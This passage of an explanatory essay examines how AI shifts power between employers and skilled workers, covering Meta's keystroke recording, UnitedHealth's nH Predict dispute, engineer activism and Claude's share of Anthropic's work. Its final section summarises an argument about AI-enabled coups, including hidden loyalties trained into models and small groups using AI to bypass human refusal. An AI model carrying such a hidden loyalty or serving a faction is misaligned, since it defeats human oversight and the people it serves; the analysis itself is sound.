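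In the first group, 30 of 31 people (97%) agreed to share, compared with 23 of 30 (77%) in the second. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was small and the gap reflects only a handful of refusals. Participants made similar choices about a real public repository. Those who agreed to share gave roughly the same kinds of material to AI as to humans. Both groups most often withheld conversations, partly because these contained private remarks about colleagues.

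Their reasons were only partly about bargaining power. People sharing with AI expected to lose more of the influence that came from their expertise than people sharing with humans did (4.1 against 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7), and more control over how others would interpret it (4.7 against 3.9). Five people sharing with AI mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one person sharing with humans. Others doubted that AI could handle feelings or nuance. People sharing with humans mentioned wanting to help others about twice as often.

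A colleague who learns a worker's methods could also replace that worker. But the colleague is only one rival and may share methods in return, whereas a company can run any number of copies of an AI system.

People sharing knowledge with AI said they would be much more willing to do so if they got credit when somebody reused it and could review, correct, restrict or withdraw it. Some wanted to stay anonymous, so credit need not mean a public name. One participant wanted to be able to revoke permission at any time, which a company can't fully honour if it has already trained a model on the material.

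### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta, which develops its own AI models, told staff about the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that would record how they used their computers. It collected keystrokes and mouse movements and, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), clicks and screenshots.

Meta said its models were good at research and coding but still struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. It said that to build agents that could use computers for people, "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". According to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), Meta also said it used the data for no other purpose.

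When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that work laptops had no such option. Token Runner, drawing on The Verge's reporting, also quotes a memo in which he described a future where AI agents "primarily do the work" and staff direct and review them.

Employees objected that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that could replace them. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme, a number that later passed 1,800. Meta then told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. In *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. The petitioners said the concession was too small and demanded that Meta scrap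 the programme.

*Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June that Meta had paused the recording because an engineer had discovered that the sensitive data it collected, including private conversations, was visible to the whole company. Earlier protests had won only the half-hour breaks.

Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the programme was still suspended. Meta hadn't cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. The company hadn't explained what it did with the data or whether it had trained any model on it. In late October, Token Runner found that accounts of this still contradicted each other.

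This is weak evidence that Meta wanted to depend less on its skilled staff. Meta said it wanted to capture how people use menus and shortcuts, which almost everyone who uses a computer knows how to do. Bosworth's memo describes a plan to automate much of the work, but a company might do that to work faster or cut costs. The employees' fear was still reasonable, even if Meta's account is accurate, because the recordings could in principle have captured far more than menus, including how an engineer tracks down a fault.

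Meta also told staff in April that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, and it made the cuts in May. The two announcements came in the same month, but that doesn't show that Meta was recording people in order to replace them.

In July, 26 employees sued Meta over the layoffs. Mion (2026) reported in *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* that they accused Meta of using AI and keystroke monitoring to pick out people who had taken medical or parental leave. According to Tilo (2026) in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, Meta replied that people make its workforce decisions. The lawsuit is about how Meta chose whom to dismiss, not whether it trained AI to do their jobs. But if the claim is true, it would contradict the assurance that Meta used the recordings only to train models.

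### Remedies and the employer's claim

Cullen and colleagues note that American law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data about their work, and that employers own the copyright in what employees produce on the job. Workers in the EU have a little more protection, because data protection law there lets people obtain a portable copy of personal data they provided. But Ekelhart and colleagues point out that this right doesn't cover what a system has inferred or derived from that data.

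In *AI and Captured Capital* (2025), the legal scholar Ajunwa uses "captured capital" to mean the coercive collection and use of worker data to help automate work and eventually displace workers, and she proposes legal remedies. Her term is narrower than expertise capture because it requires coercion. Meta's refusal to allow opt-outs might count as coercive, but it is doubtful that the term covers a support agent who corrects an AI assistant because that is the quickest way to help a customer.

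The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution in Washington, wants governments to discourage "expertise theft" by giving workers legal ownership of their capabilities and creative output. It also proposes formal ways for workers to influence how employers use technology, and taxes that treat spending on staff and on software more alike. The ownership proposal resembles what Cullen and colleagues' respondents wanted, and it has the same weakness if each worker sells alone. Letting a union or works council exercise the right for everyone would avoid that.

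Some unions already bargain over such uses. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules requiring consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) also cites agreements by the NewsGuild, which represents American journalists, that protect members' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. Spain requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. Performers and journalists can often point to a recognisable face, voice or article, but an accountant would find it harder to identify what the company had taken if its AI combined the habits of a thousand colleagues.

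Employers have a fair claim too. In the hardship example, the company wrote the policy, paid the agent, and bought the assistant. Its quality team chose her answer, and she had probably learned some of her skills from colleagues. The customer's details are confidential, so she can't just take the record with her.

Among respondents who hadn't been told how work data can train AI, half agreed that an employer who pays for work should have rights to what it produces, including recordings of how staff do it, and 14% disagreed. Explaining how the data can be used raised the share who strongly disagreed from 6% to 11%, so some workers may agree because they don't know what the recordings are for.

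If workers had full control of their records, a specialist whose records were essential to an expensive assistant could withhold them to demand better terms. Because of that risk, the company might not build the assistant.

The dispute is therefore mostly about what the wage paid for. It clearly covered the agent's help with each customer she served, but it is less clear that it covered an unlimited right to reuse her judgement after she leaves, especially if neither side thought of that when she took the job. A contract could settle this in advance by giving her a bonus for examples the company reuses, or by giving the whole team a share of the savings. In Cullen and colleagues' model, companies might also gain from such a deal if staff would otherwise hide what they know.

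Employers and workers need a practical way to carry out whatever they agree. Ekelhart and colleagues propose that systems record, as it happens, who contributed each item, for what purpose, and what engineers later made from it. Workers could then export prompts, examples and lessons that don't reveal confidential information, and a set exit procedure would list what remained. The same records could help employers show that a departing worker hadn't taken client data, or move their know-how from one software supplier to another.

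The agent might take with her, when she leaves, a general rule about how to answer customers who have lost their jobs. The company would keep the customer's name, its own payment limits, and whatever it had already trained into a model. Ekelhart and colleagues suggest storing general lessons separately from case details from the start, but say that nobody yet knows whether this can be done reliably.

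## When a professional can refuse

A company that has trained AI on its staff's judgement may still need a staff member to agree before it can act on the AI's recommendation. For example, a private insurer that wants to stop paying for an elderly American's nursing care on medical grounds normally needs a clinician to decide that the care is no longer necessary. The clinician has formal authority over the decision, but he has real authority only if he knows enough to reach his own view and can refuse without suffering for it.

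### Why a manager takes advice she could ignore

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole try to explain why people with the right to make a decision often leave it to someone else. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's board, and the board may in turn follow its top executives.

In their model, a manager employs a subordinate to investigate several possible projects and propose one. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each of them, so neither will choose blindly. Each then decides how hard to investigate. An investigation reveals either everything about the projects or nothing, and more effort raises the chance of learning everything.

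The manager and her subordinate want slightly different things. Her favourite project gives her a profit of B. His favourite gives him a private benefit of b, such as an easier job or useful experience, but gives her only αB on average. If α is close to 1, what suits him nearly always suits her. Similarly, β is the share of b that he gets from her favourite.

Suppose the manager keeps the right to decide. With probability E she learns the facts herself and picks her own favourite, whatever he says. If she learns nothing but he succeeds, which has probability e, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because αB is better than nothing. If both fail, no project goes ahead. Before the cost of her own research, she can therefore expect:

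manager's profit = E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

The subordinate has real authority in the second part of the formula. She could turn him down, but she has no reason to.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a professional's research matters only when the manager hasn't found the answer herself. He keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected gain, (1 − E) × b, where E is the chance that she finds the answer and b is his benefit if his preferred option is chosen. As she becomes better informed, she gains control, but he has less reason to learn anything. This model covers decisions where nobody yet knows the right answer, whereas in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model of pay, everybody knows in advance what slacking looks like, so closer supervision makes people work harder.

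### Giving the manager software

Aghion and Tirole also consider a manager whose information comes from public sources or past experience rather than the manager's own research. An AI recommendation can inform a manager in the same way.

Suppose a clinic is choosing a treatment programme for back pain. The manager's favourite would earn the clinic $100 a patient, and the clinician's would earn it $80 on average. To the clinician, his own favourite is worth $80 and the manager's is worth $40. An investigation that succeeds with probability e costs him 50 × e² dollars. The manager has no time to investigate, so the clinician gets his favourite if his investigation succeeds. He therefore works until he has an 80% chance of success, and the clinic can expect to earn $64 a patient.

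Now the manager gets free software that identifies her favourite programme a quarter of the time. If the clinician worked as hard as before, the clinic would earn $73 on average. But he knows that she will overrule him whenever the software succeeds, so he works less, and his chance of success falls to 60%. The clinic then earns only $61 on average, less than it did without the software.

| How often the software finds the manager's favourite | Clinician's chance of success if she can overrule him | Clinic's expected profit if she can overrule him | Clinic's expected profit if he has the final say |
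|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | $64 | $64 |
| 25% | 60% | $61 | $63.50 |
| 50% | 40% | $66 | $68 |
| 90% | 8% | $90.60 | $85.60 |

If the manager can overrule the clinician, software that succeeds less than about 44% of the time leaves the clinic worse off. With weak or middling software, the manager does better to give the clinician the final say, because he then investigates more and still takes the software's suggestion when he finds nothing himself. With very good software, she should keep the final say. This fits Aghion and Tirole's conclusion that a superior should keep authority over matters she already knows very well.

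A manager sometimes gains from a professional's right to refuse, provided the manager can't withdraw that right after reading the software's answer. A law or a contract can make the manager's promise to respect it believable.

The clinician may not want to help improve the software. At the start he has an 80% chance of getting his own way (e = 0.8), whereas an informed manager's choice would give him only half the benefit he would get from his own (β = 0.5). Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate will share information with his superior only if β is greater than e. Cullen and colleagues' workers hid what they knew to protect their wages, but this clinician would do so to keep his influence, even if his pay never changed.

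The model makes two simplifications that matter for AI. It assumes that any information a manager has is correct, but software can give wrong answers with high confidence, so a real manager may overrule a clinician who was right. It also assumes that the subordinate earns a fixed wage and doesn't respond to money, though employers often tie pay and discipline to how closely staff follow a system.

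Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates gain real authority when their manager is overloaded, because she approves whatever they propose. AI could remove that source of power by giving her an opinion on thousands of cases she will never read. It could also overload the professional, if he has to approve the software's recommendations faster than he can check them.

### Forecasting how long a patient will stay

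The dispute over nH Predict, a forecasting tool used at the American insurer UnitedHealth, is largely about who has real authority. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and many of them receive it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After leaving hospital, a patient may need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the plan decides whether to keep paying for it. Since July 2019, reviews of this care for UnitedHealth's plans have been managed by naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in May 2020.

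nH Predict compares a new patient with past ones. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, puts its database at about six million patients. The most detailed description of how staff use it is the company's own, in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they may regain, how intensive their therapy should be, how likely they are to return to hospital and how much help they will need afterwards. It also shows where similar patients went when they left.

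About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed staff) work with patients and facilities. A coordinator can approve more care but can't deny it. If she can't establish that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. Only they can refuse coverage, and UnitedHealth says they do so patient by patient, under Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan a safe discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help set the dates when they will review whether the patient still qualifies. The company says they set those dates using their own clinical judgement.

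On this account, clinicians keep all the formal authority. But according to Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. He takes this from reporting by the health news site STAT on internal documents. For a patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages over many patients. A coordinator could then keep one patient longer, but she would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

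The target and the company's description could both be accurate. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week has the right to approve it, and no software stops her. But if each extra day counts against her in a performance review, she is penalized for using that right. The patient's review dates also matter because they determine when someone next asks whether the patient should leave.

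The medical directors have the right to refuse, but there are about 16 coordinators per director. Aghion and Tirole would expect a doctor with too many cases to depend on whoever prepared the file. Data on how long the doctors spend on each case would help show whether that happens here.

### What the courts and the Senate have established

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits that Lokken appealed and that his plan didn't cover the care he received after the denial, but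 it denies nearly all of the wider allegations.

In the joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the families allege that UnitedHealth made its nurses and doctors follow nH Predict's forecasts precisely, leaving them no room to judge individual cases. UnitedHealth replies that doctors made every decision to refuse coverage. At the time of the report, the two sides had not agreed on any facts. Outside court, UnitedHealth has described the tool as a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

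In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the families' seven legal claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The other two concern the insurance contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on insurance claims, and the judge allowed the families to argue that the company broke that promise by using AI.

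The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to produce records on how it designed nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records, going back to 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. UnitedHealth had argued that these staff records were irrelevant. It does not have to disclose the tool's source code or data. The magistrate judge left open whether nH Predict decides coverage, which the parties can argue later.

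These internal records, like the ones Noble had for machine tools, could show whether UnitedHealth wanted to escape its clinicians' judgement or only wanted shorter stays. Cost is the obvious motive, since an insurer saves money when patients leave earlier, and the company argues that Congress intended these private plans to control spending. UnitedHealth also kept thousands of clinicians on the payroll. If the families are right, the company probably weakened those clinicians' judgement to spend less on care, not as an aim in itself.

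*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. According to the court's order, the report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Axios (2024) reported that the company's denial rate for advance approval requests rose each year as it introduced automated processes.

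The algorithm may not explain the whole increase, because a new company with its own staff and training took over the reviews at the same time. Requests for advance approval also differ from decisions to end a stay, the main subject of the lawsuit. UnitedHealth says its coordinators haven't used nH Predict for any part of advance approval since May 2023, which implies that they used it for some part of it before then. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare again, contrasting insurers' assurances that they were easing advance approval with newer findings by the health department's inspector general.

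The complaint's claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate gets the most attention but is the weakest figure. It is based on patients winning about 90% of the appeals they brought, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, so we would learn little about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, though some of the sickest may be unable to. If UnitedHealth is right that doctors made the decisions, the reversals also reflect on the doctors. Potter gives a lower but still high reversal rate for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of refusals of advance approval, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals appealed.

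The court has not yet decided whether the families suing UnitedHealth can represent everyone in the same position. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this, and planned for the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence, extended a deadline for the families' expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the schedule.

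### The case for limiting discretion

An expert's disagreement with a system isn't evidence that the expert is right. Professionals make mistakes, and equally qualified ones reach different decisions about similar patients. They also have interests of their own, like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. A nursing facility that is paid for each day of care has a reason to recommend another week, and a doctor may prefer the treatment he enjoys giving.

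Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, and those who did so more often hired people who left sooner. If the managers had been using knowledge that the test lacked, their exceptions should have produced better hires. How long someone stays is only one measure of a good hire, but short stays are costly for employers in high-turnover work, so the result gives them a reason other than bargaining power to restrict managers' discretion.

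In October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reported that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors with access to reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

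The gap is too large to be explained by the doctors having a bad day. But in a simulation, anyone who asks for the information gets it, whereas a real patient may leave out a symptom or look worse than her test results suggest. The hard cases were also outside a generalist's everyday work, which is less true of the emergency cases.

Whether doctors should be able to overrule a system depends on who is right when they disagree, even if the system is much more accurate overall. Suppose the software is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor overrules it in 15, including ten where it was wrong. If she gets seven of those ten right, she corrects seven errors and introduces five, so the number of correct answers rises to 82. She could do this even if she would have scored only 47 by herself. If she overruled the software at random, she would make the results worse.

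De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which calls to investigate with the help of a score that estimated the risk to the child. Because of a technical fault, the system sometimes showed them the wrong score. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had information from the call itself that the faulty score didn't reflect. The study doesn't show that more children were safe as a result.

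An employer could use such evidence to restrict exceptions where overrides usually make things worse, as in the hiring firms, and protect them where staff learn information the system doesn't have. A target that keeps everyone close to the forecast discourages good exceptions as well as bad ones. AJMC, a journal on managed care, reports that the Senate investigators recommended regulations to limit the influence of predictive technology on human decisions.

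### A power to decide or only a signature

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care isn't necessary, and they must consider the patient's own history and the recommendation of the clinician who requested it. The software also can't base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients.

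Under the law, only a person can refuse care, but software can approve it alone. That protects patients, but it gives the reviewing doctor less power than it may seem to, because the insurer chooses and pays him. The law doesn't set a minimum review time or forbid the insurer to judge him by how often he agrees with the software. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a doctor formally decided every claim but can't have exercised professional judgement on each one.

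UnitedHealth says that only doctors refuse coverage, which would meet the central requirement of the California law. The law therefore wouldn't settle the main issue in the Lokken case, which is whether the doctors and coordinators were free to disagree with the forecast. The law probably doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage plans anyway, because federal law overrides most state rules there. The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in 2024 that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's care, but insurers may still give the prediction great weight.

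A professional licence offers firmer protection, because the employer can't lawfully give the work to someone without one. A licence supports professionals' pay and also makes them answerable to a board. A nurse who thinks an order is dangerous can therefore refuse it by citing her own legal duty. Her employer may still ask another nurse, or dismiss her and dispute the reason later.

Texas gives nurses an additional protection called safe harbor. A nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would breach her duty to a patient can ask a committee made up mainly of nurses to review it. The law protects her from retaliation and from discipline by the licensing board for objecting. This comes closer to a real power to decide, because it makes refusing less risky for her and lets other professionals, not her manager, judge whether she was right. Safe harbor would work well for disputes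 over AI recommendations if nurses knew enough about the AI to explain why they disagreed.

Union contracts often give nurses something weaker than a right to refuse. Members of National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, can fill in a form called an "assignment despite objection", which records that a nurse told her supervisor an assignment was unsafe and then carried it out. The forms can help to show who was responsible for an accident, and nurses can use them to press for more staff, but the manager's decision stands on the day. If software set the number of nurses on a ward, a nurse could use the form to dispute the number, but this would not change it. California's legal limits on patients per nurse are stronger in this respect, since a hospital must meet them whatever its software predicts. They ensure that a nurse is present but don't require anyone to follow her advice.

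Aghion and Tirole thought that law or contracts should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. In their theory, workers should tend to have the final say on decisions that matter a lot to them and little to the employer. The employer can gain from this too, because workers will accept lower pay or give up control of something else in return. The theory is less helpful for decisions that matter a great deal to both, such as whether to refuse expensive care.

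Under the 2023 Hollywood writers' contract, studios cannot require writers to use AI software, so a writer can refuse it and keep the job. A care coordinator working to a forecast may not be able to do the same. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio agrees, and the studio must tell them when material it gives them came from AI. The contract also says that AI text does not count as literary material.

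A writer can't stop a studio from ordering fewer scripts, asking for changes or dropping a project. The guild's contract didn't settle whether studios may train AI on writers' past work, and it expired on 1 May 2026, so the guild had to negotiate with the studios over AI again.

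## Engineers, AI companies and control of technical decisions

Most software engineers can't cite a professional licence or a contract to refuse an assignment. They influence technical decisions because their managers can't carry those decisions out alone. Suppose an executive wants to launch an online pharmacy on 1 October, but her engineers warn that it sometimes shows one customer's prescriptions to another and that a repair will take three weeks. She has the formal authority to launch anyway, but she relies on them to tell her how serious the fault is, to run the launch and to fix whatever breaks afterwards. If she overrules them, one of them may resign or call a journalist.

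Engineers affect what a company builds, how safe its products are and when they ship, mostly through conversations that leave no record. Their influence is easier to see when they organise, as staff did at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2023.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied software and expertise under a contract that few of its staff knew about. When word spread in early 2018, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people, fewer than one in twenty of the company's staff, signed the letter, and around a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. On 1 June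 Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that Google wouldn't renew the contract after it ended in 2019. Days later Pichai published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

Some engineers went further than signing a letter and refused to do the work. That June, Bloomberg reported that a group in Google's cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", a physical separation between one customer's computers and everyone else's, which Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. A senior executive postponed the feature.

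Google may have given up Maven to keep its researchers, because few people could build such systems in 2018 and competitors were eager to hire them. But Google never gave this as its reason, and bad publicity could also explain the decision.

The victory was limited. The Defense Department continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the commitment on weapons from its principles.

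### The letter that brought back a chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with directors. The board ran a non-profit that controlled the company, an arrangement meant to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors' interests. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

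The staff could make this threat because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. If they had left, the board would have had almost nobody to run the company, so its formal authority gave it very little power.

Employees may have signed for different reasons. Many admired Altman or thought the board had handled the dismissal badly. They also owned shares, and a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion was in doubt without him.

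### Who does the work at Anthropic

A board would have had less to fear from that letter if its AI could keep the company running. AI companies increasingly give work to agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and repairing a fault, with little help. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published figures on how much of the company's work Claude does.

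Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's revised stock-market filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

The 90% figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote, so it doesn't show who decided what the code should do. If an engineer chooses a feature, rejects two drafts and approves the third, Claude still wrote the code. The equivalent figure for May was over 80%, which a widely shared post misreported as 80% of Anthropic's engineers having "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) explained that the figure was a share of code, not of people. In 2025 a writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety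 organisation, guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI also makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has used an earlier figure, a 45-fold rise in code per engineer, to ask how much can be learned from such numbers. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. If each piece of code still needed as much of that other work, her output could at most double, even if writing code took no time. A 45-fold rise therefore can't mean that people are doing the same job faster. Either they put far less thought into each line, perhaps because much of the new code matters less, or AI has also taken over some of the deciding and checking. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR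 disagree with his assumptions.

Anthropic's other main figure is closer to a measure of control. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's involvement on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no involvement to AI working entirely alone. AI "leads" a task when it does most of it from general instructions while people supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

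Claude was both the investigator and the judge, so the estimate could contain errors that a human reviewer would notice. Rating whole categories of task also hides differences in importance, since one decision about how to train a model can matter more than a hundred repairs. Errors like these are less likely to explain the rise from under 1%, unless the ratings became more generous over the six months.

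Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the step from collaborating to leading matters because AI may start to make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. An engineer who no longer writes code can still have authority if she chooses that direction, but she loses much of it if she only approves proposals she has no time to study.

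### What engineers still decide

So far, engineers seem to have kept the most important decisions. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

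Agents can also let one person attempt a wider range of work. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work it helped with. Many described taking on jobs outside their speciality. An engineer who can build a working prototype in an afternoon doesn't need to persuade a manager to lend her a team, so she may have more say over what the company builds. The survey relied on what staff told their employer about their work, and it didn't measure how often managers took their advice.

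People who review code also have power. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. If nothing ships without a reviewer's approval, a reviewer can block the work of many agents.

Managers have a strong reason to remove the bottleneck of human code review, even if they don't want to weaken anyone's position. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing 200 lines would need 45 hours a day to review 45 times as much code, so she would have to skim it or let other AI systems review most of it.

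Her bargaining power also depends on how easily colleagues could take over her agents. The Decoder describes a future sketched by Anthropic in which people still control the direction, but companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If one of those 100 were the only person who understood a large project, losing her might stop it. But her departure would barely affect the company if a colleague could use her instructions, corrections and records to run her agents the next morning.

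Anthropic says it is using Claude more because Claude speeds up its work. These figures are no evidence that the company wants to depend less on its engineers, though it may end up doing so.

### Staff who won't use AI

Some employers have dismissed staff for resisting AI. The best-known example is IgniteTech, an American business software company. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, told Fortune in August 2025 that he had replaced nearly 80% of the staff in 2023 and early 2024, after deciding that AI threatened the existence of any company slow to adopt it.

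Vaughan first tried to persuade staff. On Mondays they could work only on AI projects, with no customer calls or budget meetings, and the company spent about a fifth of its payroll on training. Vaughan said technical staff resisted most and talked mainly about what AI couldn't do, while sales and marketing staff were more enthusiastic. Some people refused outright. He concluded that "changing minds was harder than adding skills", hired AI specialists to replace those who left, and put every division under a new AI organisation. He said he would do the same again but didn't recommend it to others.

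Vaughan also reported profit margins of about 75%. This is weak evidence that he was right about AI, because a company that runs established software and cuts its staff can have high margins anyway. It also doesn't show that the engineers were wrong. AI systems in 2023 made many mistakes that would matter in a customer's software, and an engineer who pointed this out may have been doing her job. Others may have feared for their jobs or disliked a new way of working. Fortune's account comes mostly from Vaughan, so we don't know how the people he replaced would explain what happened.

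The motive Vaughan gave also differs from the one that a theory of automation as a bargaining weapon would predict. He said he got rid of people because they refused AI, not that he bought AI to get rid of people who could refuse. The effect on the remaining staff could still be similar, because anyone who objected to the next technical decision would remember what had happened to the last objectors. This effect is an inference, and Vaughan didn't say he intended it.

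Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had told all the company's engineers to start using AI coding tools by the end of the week. He said he then called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't, and dismissed the ones who had no good reason. Requiring engineers to use a tool is a much smaller demand than requiring them to accept its answers, and most employers may reasonably choose their staff's tools. The dismissals threatened professional judgement only if engineers then felt unable to reject the code.

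### The "many hands" argument

Leaders who need many people's cooperation can't do whatever they like, because some of those people may refuse. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. A government or company that could replace its soldiers, officials and engineers with AI would no longer need to persuade them.

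They describe three dangers. Leaders could openly deploy AI that obeys only them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that others would use it without knowing whom it served. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan, hack or persuade better than everyone else. Building in a hidden loyalty depends especially on engineers. Today, somebody would have to alter the training data or methods, and colleagues might notice. If AI did most of that work, fewer people would need to know.

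If each person on a secret project has a 5% chance of refusing or telling outsiders, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one will do so rises quickly with the number of staff.

| People the project needs | Chance that nobody refuses or tells |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 10 | 60% |

Real people don't decide independently in this way. Leaders choose loyal staff, one person's refusal encourages others, and a manager can often replace a lone objector. Many terrible projects have found plenty of willing workers. The table still shows why cutting a project from 100 people to ten could matter even if the ten were no more obedient than the rest.

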